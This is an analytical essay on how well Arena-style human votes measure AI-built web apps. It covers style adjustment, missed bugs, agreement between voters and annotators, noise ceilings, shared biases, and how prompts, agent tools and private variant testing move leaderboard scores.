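Arena developed a statistical method for separating style from other qualities in chatbot answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it after users wondered why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and the Claude models so low. One suspicion was that voters favoured long, heavily formatted answers, whatever their content.

The method extends the Bradley–Terry model with terms for the differences in style between the two answers:

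log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + (γ₁ × difference in length) + (γ₂ × difference in headers) + …

LMSYS used four traits: the length of the answer and its number of headers, lists and bold passages. The software estimates the models' strengths and the coefficients γ together from the votes. If longer answers win more often than their models' strengths would explain, γ₁ is positive. The strengths are then estimates of how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

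LMSYS measures each difference relative to the size of the two answers. For lengths a and b, it calculates (a − b)/(a + b), then normalises the result to put the traits on a common scale. Before normalisation, answers of 520 and 500 tokens have a relative difference of 20/1,020, or 0.02. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens also differ by 20 tokens, but their relative difference is 20/60, or 0.33.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold passages. If two models are equally strong and one answer is longer by one unit on the normalised scale, the longer answer has a 56% chance of winning, equivalent to a lead of 43 Arena points. The same difference in headers gives a chance of just under 51%.

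The adjustment changed the ranking considerably, though ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

LMSYS warned that the analysis was observational. An answer that explains its reasoning step by step may be longer and also more likely to be correct. In that case, the length coefficient would include some of the effect of quality. The coefficients also depend on which traits the analyst includes. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with more lists tend to be longer.

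### Web app scores have no such adjustment

Arena has not published a style-adjusted leaderboard for web apps. Its description of its public leaderboard data lists style-controlled versions for four of its ten arenas (text, vision, search and documents) and a single version for web development. Arena's changelog mentions no style control for web apps between July 2025 and late October 2026. When Arena corrected for two other biases in May 2026, it again named only those four arenas.

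In *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*, LMArena promised to check whether changes to the voting site's interface affect how people vote, and to compensate for any effect. This promise doesn't cover the styling of the apps themselves.

Arena could not simply apply its style adjustment for text to web apps. Headers and bold type have little to do with whether a chatbot's answer is right, but the layout of a landing page is part of what the user asked for. Arena lists design, taste and aesthetics among the qualities voters should assess, so removing their effect would make the score narrower than the site intends. Style also affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, so in August 2025 Arena temporarily went back to unadjusted scores on its search leaderboard.

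Choosing which traits to adjust for would also be difficult. An app that can export a chart, undo a mistake and filter a table needs more buttons than one that can't, so if Arena adjusted for the number of buttons, it would take away credit for useful features. Adjusting for page length would similarly take away credit from a shop that displays more products.

A style-adjusted board could still be useful beside the main one, because a model that dropped sharply on it would deserve a closer look. But it could not show what causes voters to choose an app. LMSYS proposed randomised trials to answer that question for text. An equivalent trial for web apps would change only the colours and typefaces of a working app and let people vote between the two versions. Another trial would keep the styling and break one feature.

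## Do votes register whether the app works?

How well votes register whether an app works depends a good deal on where it breaks, because voters can only penalize faults they encounter. They see immediately when an app fails to compile, but they may all vote without discovering that an app loses its data overnight.

### Apps that do not start

Early WebDev Arena voters chose "both bad" in 18% of battles, compared with 16% for voters in text chat. Ordinary ties differed more, and Arena puts them at 7.8% for apps and 16% for chat. (The two chat figures add up to 32%, but Arena gives the total as 35% elsewhere in the same post.) About 70% of the votes without a winner were "both bad" for apps, compared with 50% for chat.

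Arena names Llama 3.1 as the main source of the broken code behind many of the "both bad" votes. Llama 3.1 also had the lowest score of the 25 models on the board. It was 82 points below the next one and 551 below the leader, which by the Bradley–Terry formula means it would win about 4% of its battles against the leader. One would expect a score this low if voters reject apps that do not run. But a model that often writes broken code probably also builds worse apps when the code does run, so the score does not show how much of the gap is due to the failures.

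Battles in which only one app ran would be better evidence, but Arena's post does not report their results separately, and Li et al. and Chi et al. excluded such battles from their datasets. Still, few people would choose a blank page over a working game, so votes almost certainly register this kind of failure.

Strong models now rarely build apps that fail to run. For the benchmark WebCraftBench, Liu and colleagues at Tencent had Claude Opus 5 build 369 apps, and nine of them (2.4%) could not run because of missing files, deployment errors or a wrongly declared port.

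### A Sudoku game that crashed

An app can also load normally and then break when the user tries its main feature. Liu and colleagues had an AI agent use each of the other 360 apps while software recorded which parts of the code ran. In 15 apps, less than 70% of the functions ran. When the researchers inspected such apps by hand, they typically found a failure that blocked further use, such as an entry page that reported an error or a button whose code crashed. Counting the nine apps that never started, up to one in fifteen of this model's apps had a serious failure that a user would encounter early.

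An app that crashes can still win a battle. In one battle on Tencent's internal copy of Code Arena, two models each built a Sudoku game. The voter preferred the one with a polished, visually coherent page, even though it crashed once the player entered the game and the other, sparser-looking one worked.

Liu and colleagues found this case while comparing votes in 197 battles with automated scores for looks, usability and how well each app met the request. In the 50 battles with the widest gaps in score, this was the only vote for the lower-scoring app. The other Sudoku had scored higher because it was easier to use and met the request better, which outweighed its plainer looks.

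The voter may have judged the opening page and never started a game, or may have seen the crash and still thought the polished version was closer to what they wanted. The game may also have worked for the voter and crashed only in the later test. Liu and colleagues note that one cannot tell from the vote alone how the person weighed looks against reliability. A careless click is less likely than usual, because annotators had checked the votes.

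This single case shows that a voter can prefer a broken app, but not how often that happens. Estimating the rate would require the number of battles in which exactly one app crashed on its main path, which Liu and colleagues do not report. They also do not describe the other 28 disagreements, all from battles with closer scores. Some of those may well involve the same trade-off, because when a polished app that crashes is compared with a plain one that works, the difference in looks partly offsets the difference in function, and the overall scores will often be close.

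Across individual apps in the same study, scores for looks had a correlation of only 0.36 with scores for usability and 0.32 with scores for meeting the request. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, someone who voted purely on looks would pick the less usable of two randomly chosen apps about 38% of the time.

When scores were averaged across each model's apps, the correlation between looks and usability was much higher, at 0.85. By the same calculation, the model with the better-looking apps would also have the more usable ones in about 82% of comparisons. A leaderboard based only on looks would therefore rank models roughly by usability, with some clear exceptions. MiniMax-M3 was close to average for looks but last of 17 models for usability, while GPT-5.6 Sol was first for looks and sixth for usability. An LLM judge gave all these scores, so their accuracy depends on its assessments.

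### Faults that take longer to find

An app can look better than its rival and still be broken, so Chi and colleagues collected a second dataset, separate from their battles, to study whether apps work. It contains 67 conversations from June 2026 in which users built a game step by step with Arena's Agent Mode, a service where an AI agent carries out tasks. The median conversation had seven user messages and lasted 51 minutes from first message to last, including any time the user spent away from the screen.

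To find faults, the researchers had a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, search each conversation for user complaints and turn each one into a requirement that the game had failed to meet at that point. For instance, if a user complained that the character fell through platforms, the requirement was that the character must be able to stand on them. A person then checked that each requirement was sensible and that that version of the game failed to meet it.

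This produced 323 broken requirements. Another 89 counted as working because the user had confirmed a fix or had not repeated the complaint, and a person had verified the result. The requirements cover 222 versions of the games, and versions with faults had a median of two faults each.

The list starts from complaints, so it leaves out everything that worked from the beginning and any faults that users never noticed or mentioned. The figures therefore don't mean that 78% of what the models built was broken. They do show that people who keep working on a game find specific faults in it, often more than one per version.

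The median battle voter in Chi and colleagues' other dataset spent about three minutes on both apps combined, much less than most of these users spent on one game. Voters therefore probably miss some of the faults that longer use reveals, such as an enemy that freezes on the third level or a score that resets after a second game. This is an inference, because the two datasets cover different sessions and nobody voted on the 67 games. The games dataset also does not show how long each user had played before noticing a fault. Some faults, such as a character that falls through the floor, would be obvious to a voter within seconds.

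Suppose someone asks for a to-do list and gets two apps that both let them add, tick off and delete tasks. App A looks better, but it keeps the tasks only in the page's temporary memory, so they vanish when the user reloads the page. App B looks plainer but saves the tasks in the browser's storage. App A is useless to anyone who wants to use the list again tomorrow, but voters who never reload the page won't notice the fault and may choose it for its looks.

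The share of votes for B is

share for B = d × p + (1 − d) × q

where d is the share of voters who reload the page, p is the share of those voters who choose B, and q is the share of the others who choose B. Let q be 45%, because A looks somewhat better, and let everyone who loses their tasks vote for B, so that p is 100%. If one voter in ten reloads, B gets 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.45, or 50.5% of the votes. The two apps come out almost level, although one of them cannot do its job. If half the voters reload, B gets 72.5%.

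If every battle between the two models went this way, the fault would lower A's model's score by about 38 Arena points in the first case and about 200 in the second. The numbers are invented, but the formula applies to any hidden fault. The penalty depends on both how many voters find the fault and how much they mind it.

### What running the code adds

Voters who test an app only briefly still learn things they could not easily learn from its code. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a voting site built on this idea. The site works much like Chatbot Arena, except that it runs the generated programs and lets users try them and edit the code before voting. One example is a request for a photo gallery that adapts to screen size. Both models' code looks reasonable, but when it runs, one gallery shows a working grid of sharp images and the other falls short.

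Zhuo and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that people often misjudge whether code is correct if they do not run it. Their own measurements, however, come from LLM judges rather than from comparing people who could run the code with people who could not. They gave 15 judges the code from 4,731 comparisons and asked them to predict whether the voter had preferred A, preferred B or chosen neither. They then repeated the test with the results of running the code, such as error messages and screenshots.

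Thirteen of the 15 judges agreed with the votes more often when they had these results. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, and the best judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, went from 58.7% to 66.2%. The two exceptions, both versions of InternVL3, did much worse, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to difficulty handling images and text together.

The gain suggests that votes depend partly on what people see when the program runs. It may reflect the program's appearance as much as its function, because the judges received only initial screenshots and did not interact with the program. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's agreement rose by only 4.2 points for web design, compared with 20.1 points for diagrams, where the picture is the whole product.

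Most people on the site tested the programs briefly. Of 5,557 recorded sessions, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. Users of React apps clicked about six times on average. In one session that Zhuo and colleagues describe, a user tried an event planner by picking a date, entering a time and a video link, and typing a placeholder name. The user then complained that the design was boring and asked for emojis and brighter colours. Those steps are a sensible test of the main function, but they would not show whether the planner keeps the event after a reload or accepts a date in the past.

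However, Zhuo and colleagues have evidence that longer testing might not change many votes. They asked two programmers, each with more than five years' experience, to judge 470 of the comparisons again. The programmers had to run all the code, test the results carefully and decide within ten minutes. One agreed with 80.4% of the original votes and the other with 86.0%, while they agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. The programmers therefore agreed with each other about as often as with the voters, but they should have agreed with each other clearly more often if the voters had regularly missed faults that careful testers find.

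Zhuo and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreements to the task being interactive. Often both programs ran but differed in input handling, error messages or the steps a user had to take. Experts who tried different things could reasonably reach different verdicts.

This is the best evidence that quick votes are not badly wrong about function, but ten minutes is still too short to find faults that appear after days of use or with hundreds of saved records. The original voters may also have been more careful than those on other sites. Zhuo and colleagues recruited 15 experienced volunteers to contribute votes under detailed guidelines, and they kept only conversations in which the user sent at least two messages and ran the code.

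### What people say matters most

When asked directly, people rank function above looks, though not by a wide margin. *WebCoderBench* surveyed staff at the company that had supplied the benchmark's requests, asking them to imagine themselves as users and rank nine qualities of a generated web app by importance. Of the 899 responses, it kept only the 141 that had taken more than two minutes.

They converted the rankings into weights with the Borda count, which gives a quality more points the higher a participant places it. Each weight is a quality's share of all points, so nine equally popular qualities would get 11.1% each. The published figures fit a count in which first place earns eight points and last place none. If that is the count they used, each quality's average place can be calculated from its weight.

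| Quality | What it covers | Weight | Average place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional alignment | Functions match the request | 13.8% | 4.0 |
| Content alignment | Text and media match the request | 12.5% | 4.5 |
| Content quality | Clear text, sharp images, rich information | 12.1% | 4.6 |
| Code quality | Correct code without bugs | 12.0% | 4.7 |
| Performance | Fast loading, smooth running | 11.5% | 4.9 |
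| Accessibility | Works for disabled people and on different devices | 9.9% | 5.4 |
| Visual alignment | Layout and colours match the request | 9.7% | 5.5 |
| Maintainability | Code is easy to read and change | 9.6% | 5.5 |
| Visual quality | Attractive, professional look | 9.0% | 5.8 |

Functional alignment ranked first and visual quality last, but the average ranks are close together. Random ranking would have given each quality an average rank of fifth. Functional alignment averaged only one place better, so many participants must have ranked other qualities above it. Opinions also varied by profession. Product managers gave functional alignment a weight of 17.3%, while the two designers gave visual quality 20.8%, the highest weight any group gave any quality. Two people are too few to represent designers, but the difference shows how much the result depends on who answers.

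The Sudoku vote and the finding that the opening screen alone helps to predict votes on games do not necessarily show that people vote against their stated priorities. The participants in this ranking were employees of one company, and they ranked abstract qualities with no apps in front of them. Voters choose between two particular apps, and a quality can only decide the choice if the apps visibly differ in it. Someone who cares most about function will still choose by looks if both apps seem to work.

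With current models, both apps in a battle may often work as requested. In WebCraftBench, the LLM judge found that the 17 models met between 87.2% and 97.6% of the functional criteria. The top two models overall met 96.7% and 95.4%. With about seven functional criteria per request, the first would fail one criterion in roughly every four apps and the second one in every three, so in most battles between them both apps would pass every functional check. Their scores for looks differed more, at 53.5 and 59.1 out of 100. The criteria cover only what the user asked for, so an app can meet all of them and still lose its data on a reload. But a voter who tests the requested functions will often find no difference, and may then choose the better-looking app even if they care most about function.

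The survey therefore does not show that votes misrepresent what people want, but it does mean that a high Arena score is not safe evidence of reliability. Voters who put function first can still produce a ranking that depends largely on looks. Arena's own announcement of Code Arena describes correctness as only part of real development.

### Planting a bug

The direct way to measure how much a fault reduces an app's votes would be to plant one in a working app and count the votes. Chi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Zhuo and colleagues all studied faults the models happened to produce, and none of them ran this test.

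Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could copy a working app, break one feature in the copy and let people vote between the two. Because the apps look identical, voters who miss the bug have no reason to prefer either one and should split evenly. If everyone who finds the bug chooses the working version, that version's share of the votes is (1 + d)/2, where d is again the share of voters who find the bug. If the working version won 60% of the votes, one voter in five would have found the bug. With 400 votes, the margin of error would be about five percentage points on the 60% and about ten on d.

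The researchers could move the bug from the start button to the second level, and then to something that happens only after a reload, to measure how quickly voters stop noticing it as it becomes harder to find. They could then give the broken copy the better design and count how many people find the bug but vote for that copy anyway.

Voting sites could partly answer that last question without planting anything. Zhuo and colleagues let voters optionally judge correctness and design separately, in addition to casting an overall vote. A voter who marks one app as more correct but votes for the other has knowingly put something else ahead of function.

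## How noisy is a single vote, and would other people cast it the same way?

The two programmers who rejudged votes on BigCodeArena agreed with the voters about as often as with each other. Li and colleagues ran a similar test on WebDev Arena, but their two annotators agreed with each other far more often than with the original votes.

### Relabelling 100 battles

Li and colleagues used 1,713 battles, filtered from 10,501 public ones. The largest cut, from 6,730 battles to 2,460, came from using language models to screen the requests for safety, clarity and interaction.

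To pass the screening, a request had to score at least 8 out of 10 for interaction, which roughly meant it implied several things for a user to do. Among the scale's examples, a site for selling craft chocolate scored 5, and a request for an "incredibly beautiful design" scored 3. The study therefore left out many of the battles where looks matter most, and people may disagree even more about those.

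Two annotators tried both apps in each of 100 sampled battles and chose A, B or a tie, without a list of criteria. Both had co-written the paper and had backgrounds in computer science and software engineering. In a later test on 50 battles, annotators had a rubric.

| Who is compared | Battles | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators and original votes, no rubric | 100 | 53.0% | 77.4% |
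| Two annotators, no rubric | 100 | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| Annotators, rubric written by a person | 50 | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| Annotators, rubric written by a language model | 50 | 90.0% | 95.1% |

Excluding ties, the annotators disagreed with the voter about the winner in more than 20% of battles, but disagreed with each other in less than 10%. This suggests that voters make mistakes that more careful people avoid.

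The size of the gap is uncertain because the figures without ties come from about 70 battles at most. The margin of error on the 77.4% is around ten percentage points, and the true gap could be from about 2 to 26 points. The annotators may also have agreed so often because they had designed the benchmark together and developed a shared standard.

The BigCodeArena figures, 80.4% and 86.0%, can be compared with those in the last column. Zhuo and colleagues' kappa values, which correct agreement for chance, imply that chance agreement was about 50%, as expected for a choice between two options. Agreement may be higher for BigCodeArena's votes because some came from the recruited volunteers.

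Liu and colleagues do not say how many votes the annotators changed, so the corrected votes at Tencent cannot provide a third estimate.

### Why ties cause so much disagreement

Most of the disagreement in the relabelling study was about whether there was a winner at all. The two annotators gave the same answer in 65 of the 100 battles. When both named a winner, they chose the same one 91.3% of the time. Even if all 65 agreements were on a winner, they named opposite winners in at most 6 battles at that rate. In at least 29 of their 35 disagreements, then, one annotator called a tie and the other did not. By the same calculation, at least two thirds of the disagreements between annotators and voters involved a tie.

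To call a tie, a person has to decide how big a difference must be before it counts. If two people compare two weather dashboards and both think A has a slightly clearer chart, one might vote for A and the other call a tie because their thresholds differ. WebDev Arena's "both bad" option requires another threshold, and Li and colleagues point out that it can hide battles in which one flawed app is clearly better than the other.

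People vary widely in how readily they call a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgements, some annotators never called a tie, while one did so in 25.7% of comparisons. Those who called more ties tended to agree less with the consensus.

The 53% figure therefore makes votes look wrong more often than they are. On a leaderboard that counts a tie as half a win, a mistaken tie also distorts the score only half as much as a vote for the wrong app. But the 77.4% is probably too high, because leaving out ties removes many of the closest battles. If people had to pick a winner in those, their choices might be little better than chance.

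### What did the rubric change?

Each rubric was a tree of yes-or-no checks. Those Gemini 2.5 Pro generated from users' requests had about 30 checks on average, with roughly four on the app's purpose, 16 on its visible elements and 11 on its interactive behaviour. The annotators' guidelines prioritised working features over looks unless the request emphasised design, and required them to name a winner if they saw any important difference. Annotators used the rubric to decide difficult cases.

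Agreement between annotators rose by 27 points with ties counted, but by only four points without them. The annotators had already agreed on nearly all the winners, so they mainly changed when they called a tie. If they were already using the guidelines in the 50-battle test, the instruction about ties could explain much of the improvement.

One interpretation is that the rubric removes error. A voter who would have forgotten to test the search box now tests it, and overlooking a broken search box is a mistake rather than a matter of taste. On this reading, the rubric-based label is the choice the voter would have made with more time and attention. This is close to the view of Li and colleagues, who wanted labels that reflect objective quality more than subjective bias.

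The other interpretation is that annotators using the rubric answer a different question from the voter's. Suppose a user asks for a recipe site. App A passes 27 of the 30 checks and app B passes 24, but the user finds B more pleasant and would rather cook from it. The user can reasonably vote for B, but two annotators who follow the rubric will both choose A. Almost any precise rule produces agreement, even one as simple as picking the app with more buttons. Li and colleagues also found that some generated rubrics for general requests were too specific or too broad, so annotators may have checked for things the user never wanted.

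Researchers could test these interpretations by showing the original voters what the rubric revealed and asking whether they wanted to change their votes. Li and colleagues did not do this or report how often the rubric-based labels matched the original votes. The gap that existed before anyone used a rubric is better evidence of voter error, because the annotators were then answering much the same open question as the voters.

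### The noise ceiling

If votes contain errors, even a perfect automated grader will disagree with some of them. The highest agreement it can reach is called the noise ceiling.

To calculate it, leave ties aside and suppose that each battle has a careful label, which is the choice a diligent judge would make. Let a be the probability that the grader matches this label, and q the probability that the vote does. The grader and the vote agree if both match the label or both miss it, because with two options, two misses land on the same app. If their errors are independent,

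agreement = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

If q is 0.774, as in the relabelling study, and a is 0.85, the expected agreement is 0.658 + 0.034, or about 69%. The value for a is about how often a person matched the finished labels in Li and colleagues' benchmark, with ties counted. A perfect grader (a = 1) would agree with 77.4% of the votes. Because q is so uncertain, the table also gives results for values of q about ten points lower and higher.

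| How often the grader matches the careful label | Agreement if q = 0.67 | Agreement if q = 0.774 | Agreement if q = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 85% | 62% | 69% | 76% |
| 100% (noise ceiling) | 67% | 77% | 87% |

Noise also makes graders look more alike than they are. With q at 0.774, an extra point of accuracy adds only about half a point of agreement with the votes, so two graders four points apart in accuracy differ by about two points in agreement.

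A noise ceiling might explain why larger reward models did little better in one test by Chi and colleagues. On 3,327 battles between games, models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters agreed with 70.2%, 70.2% and 71.4% of the votes when they had both code and recordings. Another of their reward models reached 75.0% on the games in the main dataset, which suggests that the ceiling for games is higher than 71%, although this was a single model on different battles. The short recordings or the limited training data could also have limited the models' agreement with the votes.

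By the formula above, a perfect grader would match one person's choices more often than two people match each other, because both people make errors. Researchers sometimes still treat agreement between two people as the ceiling on a model's accuracy. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that experts who compared research reports agreed with each other 71.4% of the time, and calls this a "practical upper bound" for models trained on their choices. Two people who each match the careful label with probability q agree with each other q² + (1 − q)² of the time. Agreement of 71.4% implies a q of about 0.83, so a perfect grader could exceed that bound and match about 83% of an expert's choices.

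An automated judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. In *ReFigBench* (2026), which compares reconstructions of scientific figures, an automated judge matched 72.4% of people's choices. Independent annotators agreed on 59.1% of the 154 pairs that more than one of them judged, although ties may have lowered that figure.

Careful labels also contain errors, but the same algebra can estimate each judge's accuracy, meaning how often the judge matches an ideal, unobserved label. For any two judges with independent errors, 2 × agreement − 1 equals the product of their values for 2 × accuracy − 1. The WebDev Arena figures give an accuracy of about 95% for the annotators and 80% for the votes. The BigCodeArena figures give 91% for the votes and 87% and 94% for the two programmers. All these estimates assume that the errors are independent, which they probably are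 not.

### When voters and graders share a bias

A voter and a grader may both prefer an app because its page looks polished. If that app is the worse one, their shared mistake counts as agreement in the test.

If the vote differs from the careful label in 226 of 1,000 battles and the grader differs from it in 150, how often the vote and the grader agree depends on how many of these errors occur in the same battles.

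| Battles that both get wrong | Agreement | Grader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 34 (independent errors) | 69% | 85% |
| 100 | 82% | 85% |
| 150 (all the grader's errors) | 92% | 85% |

Each additional shared error raises the agreement by two battles, because two disagreements become one battle that both get wrong and one that both get right. The grader is no more accurate in the bottom row than in the top one.

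A flawed grader can agree with the votes more often than a perfect one. If a grader is wrong in 250 of 1,000 battles but shares 200 of those errors with the voters, it agrees with 92% of the votes, while a perfect grader would agree with only 77%. Agreement well above the estimated noise ceiling is therefore suspicious. Either the votes are more accurate than the estimate assumed, or the grader shares the voters' biases.

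The number of errors that voters and graders share in practice is unknown. Measuring the overlap requires an original vote, a careful label and a grader's choice for each battle. Li and colleagues had all three for the 654 battles in their finished benchmark but do not report the overlap.

The same problem affects the comparison between annotators and voters. If all of them favour polished apps, they will agree more often than they would from accuracy alone, and the votes will seem more reliable than they are.

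### Error or taste?

Two people can thoroughly test both apps in a battle and still prefer different ones, so a battle doesn't always have one right answer, although the discussion so far has assumed it does. When each battle has only one vote, researchers can't distinguish these differences in taste from mistakes. They need many people to judge the same pairs.

Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, asked 20 people to judge the same 600 pairs of generated mobile screens. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the screens from 100 written descriptions. For each pair, participants chose one screen and rated it "better" or "much better" than the other. They could not call a tie.

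On average, two participants agreed on the winner only 62.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25. Agreement fell to 38.6% when the strength of the preference also had to match. One reason is that participants set their own thresholds for "much better", as they did for ties, and individuals chose it in anywhere from 0.17% to 93.67% of their answers.

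*DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) reports the same agreement figures, 62.4% and 0.25, but it describes the same dataset, so it does not independently confirm them. The earlier paper calls the 20 participants professional designers, while the later one says they ranged from students who had taken an interface design course to people whose jobs involved design.

Several findings suggest that much of the disagreement was taste:

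- Thirteen of the participants looked again at the 106 most evenly split pairs and kept 92.7% of their choices. If they had been guessing, they would have changed about half. They could see their earlier answers, though, which probably made them less likely to change.
- Their written reasons were consistent. People who stressed readability over visual polish for one set of screens tended to do so for another, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two sets. The correlation was 0.84 for preferring simple or more complete screens, but only 0.53 for preferring light or dark themes.
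- Models trained on one participant's choices predicted that person's other choices better than models trained on the pooled data, which contained 20 times as many examples. If the disagreement had been random error, there would have been no personal pattern to learn.

Some of it was still noise, since Peng and colleagues mention that some people switched sides when they saw repeated or similar comparisons, though they do not say how often. Personal taste was also hard to learn from a few answers. Eight choices from a new user raised the accuracy of the researchers' prediction method only from 61.1% to 62.1%.

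Differences in taste also limit how well any grader can predict a single vote, even if nobody votes by mistake. Participants agreed with the majority in 66.9% of cases when the preference was weak and 77.7% when it was strong, or about 70% overall. A grader that always predicted the majority's choice would therefore have been wrong about an individual's choice about 30% of the time.

Voters in an ordinary battle probably agree more often than these participants did. The participants compared variants of the same screen by two strong models and spent only about 15 to 24 seconds on each pair. On a voting site, one app may be much worse than the other or fail to run. The relabelling study on WebDev Arena, where the apps were more interactive, found higher agreement. Among these participants, agreement varied with the kind of screen: it was 72% for forms but only 54–57% for login screens, media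 players, camera screens and pages of terms.

### What thousands of votes average out

A leaderboard can survive a lot of random error. Suppose careful judges would prefer model X's apps to model Y's in 70% of battles, but one vote in five goes to the wrong app by accident. X's share of the votes is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%

X still leads, but by about 85 Arena points instead of the 147 it would have without errors. Random errors shrink the gaps between scores without changing the models' order, as long as the errors are equally common for all models. X's share of the vote also falls from 20 to 12 percentage points above an even split, so it takes about (20/12)², or 2.8, times as many votes to establish the lead with the same confidence.

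A bias that voters share can reverse a ranking. Suppose X's apps look better but Y's work better. Careful judges who test everything would choose X's apps in 45% of battles, while voters who spend a few minutes choose them in 55%. After 100 votes, the margin of error is ten points, so the result is unclear. After 10,000 votes, the margin is one point and X is clearly ahead. The extra votes give a more precise measure of which apps people prefer after a few minutes, but they also make the wrong answer about which apps work better look more certain.

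Researchers who combine several LLM judges face the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that a consensus can average out independent noise but offers less protection against failures that the judges share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts a number on the loss in its title. A standard formula for n judges whose errors all have the same correlation r with one another is

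effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nine judges are worth two independent ones if the correlation between their errors, r, is about 0.44. Even a much smaller correlation matters in a large crowd. If voters' errors about a pair of models had a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 votes would be worth about 99 independent ones, and more votes could never raise this above 100.

Differences in taste average out differently. Each battle gets whichever visitor happens to be there, so one person's liking for dark themes acts much like random error, and the score settles on the average taste of the site's visitors. Another group of people could have a different average. If 60% of visitors prefer light themes, a model that favours light themes has an advantage, but it would lose that advantage if enough people who prefer dark themes joined the site, even if its apps stayed the same.

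## What moves a model's score besides the quality of its apps?

A different crowd of voters could give the same apps different scores. The voting site's set-up could also change a model's score, because the site decides what instructions and tools the model gets and how it must reply. The developer decides which version of the model to publish.

### Instructions, tools and effort

The set-up can affect a model's score. In Arena's tests, WebDev Arena's fixed reply format lowered models' scores by between 12.98 and 88.76 points. By the score formula, a model without the format would beat the same model with it in 51.9% of battles if the gap were 12.98 points, and in 62.5% if it were 88.76. For comparison, 89 points separated second place from ninth on LMArena's Code Arena board of 29 December 2025.

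Without the format, a Gemini model gained 88.76 points and o3-mini-high gained 16.08. Unequal gains like these can change the ranking. If the two models had tied with the format, the Gemini model would have led by 73 points without it and won about 60% of their battles.

The format also constrained some models more than others. Some had no built-in way to produce it, so WebDev Arena let them write their code freely and had a small OpenAI model convert the result. The freedom may have helped these models, but they also depended on the OpenAI model to copy their code without errors.

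Epoch AI notes that WebDev Arena gave every model the same system prompt. This made the comparison consistent, but the prompt probably held back models that are good at precise layouts or illustrations, because it told them to avoid exact pixel sizes and to use plain grey boxes as placeholder images. Arena published no test of how the scores would change with another prompt. In April 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allowed developers to choose a system prompt for a public model, but the October 2026 version no longer includes that permission.

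On Code Arena, models work through agent software, which passes them files and runs their commands. The best measurement of how such software affects scores comes from a benchmark that uses automated tests instead of votes. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4 solved 50.5% of the programming tasks with software that offered only a command line, and 54.7% with Codex, OpenAI's own agent program. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini went from 38.3% to 50.7%, and the even smaller nano went from 37.4% to 52.1%, moving slightly ahead of mini. Votes on apps could well shift in the same way, but nobody has published a similar comparison for Code Arena.

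Arena's changelog has separate entries for models that run in Codex, and for claude-opus-5 at "high" and "max" reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts. So each score applies to a model in a particular set-up. Someone who runs the same model with less reasoning effort or in another coding tool may get noticeably different apps.

A model's score also depends on which votes Arena counts. In July 2026 Arena recalculated claude-fable-5's Code Arena score using only votes from 1 July onwards, without giving a reason in the changelog. Two months earlier, it had found that voters in one kind of battle favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been chatting with. Arena's correction for this did not cover the web app boards. A preference for the left should even out over many battles if the site assigns sides at random.

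### Testing many variants and publishing one

A developer often has several candidate versions of a model before a release. Arena lets the developer enter them under code names and shares their scores privately. The developer can then release whichever version it likes, and the scores of the others never appear on the leaderboard.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined this practice using data on about two million battles and 243 models. They counted 27 private models from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and 10 from Google between January and March. Meta had another 16 on Arena's vision board, for a total of 43. The study covers text chat and vision but did not count private models on the coding boards, so there is no comparable figure for web apps.

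The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose every variant has a true score of 1,400, and each test is equally likely to come out 10 points too high or 10 points too low. With one variant, the errors average out to zero. With two, the better result is too low only if both tests are, which happens a quarter of the time. The average excess is

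¾ × 10 − ¼ × 10 = 5 points

With three variants it is 7.5 points. The developer has not improved anything, but has had more chances to be lucky.

Real errors follow something closer to a bell curve, and their size depends on the number of votes. Using the earlier rule of thumb for a score's standard error (347 divided by the square root of the number of battles), the average excess for identical variants would be roughly this:

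| Variants tested | Excess with 1,000 votes each | Excess with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues found much larger gains in simulations, about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena replied that the effect is only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the researchers chose the width of the bell curve from which the simulation drew scores, and that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants. Arena seems to be right about how much luck adds to a score, but 10 or 20 points can still move a model several places near the top of a board.

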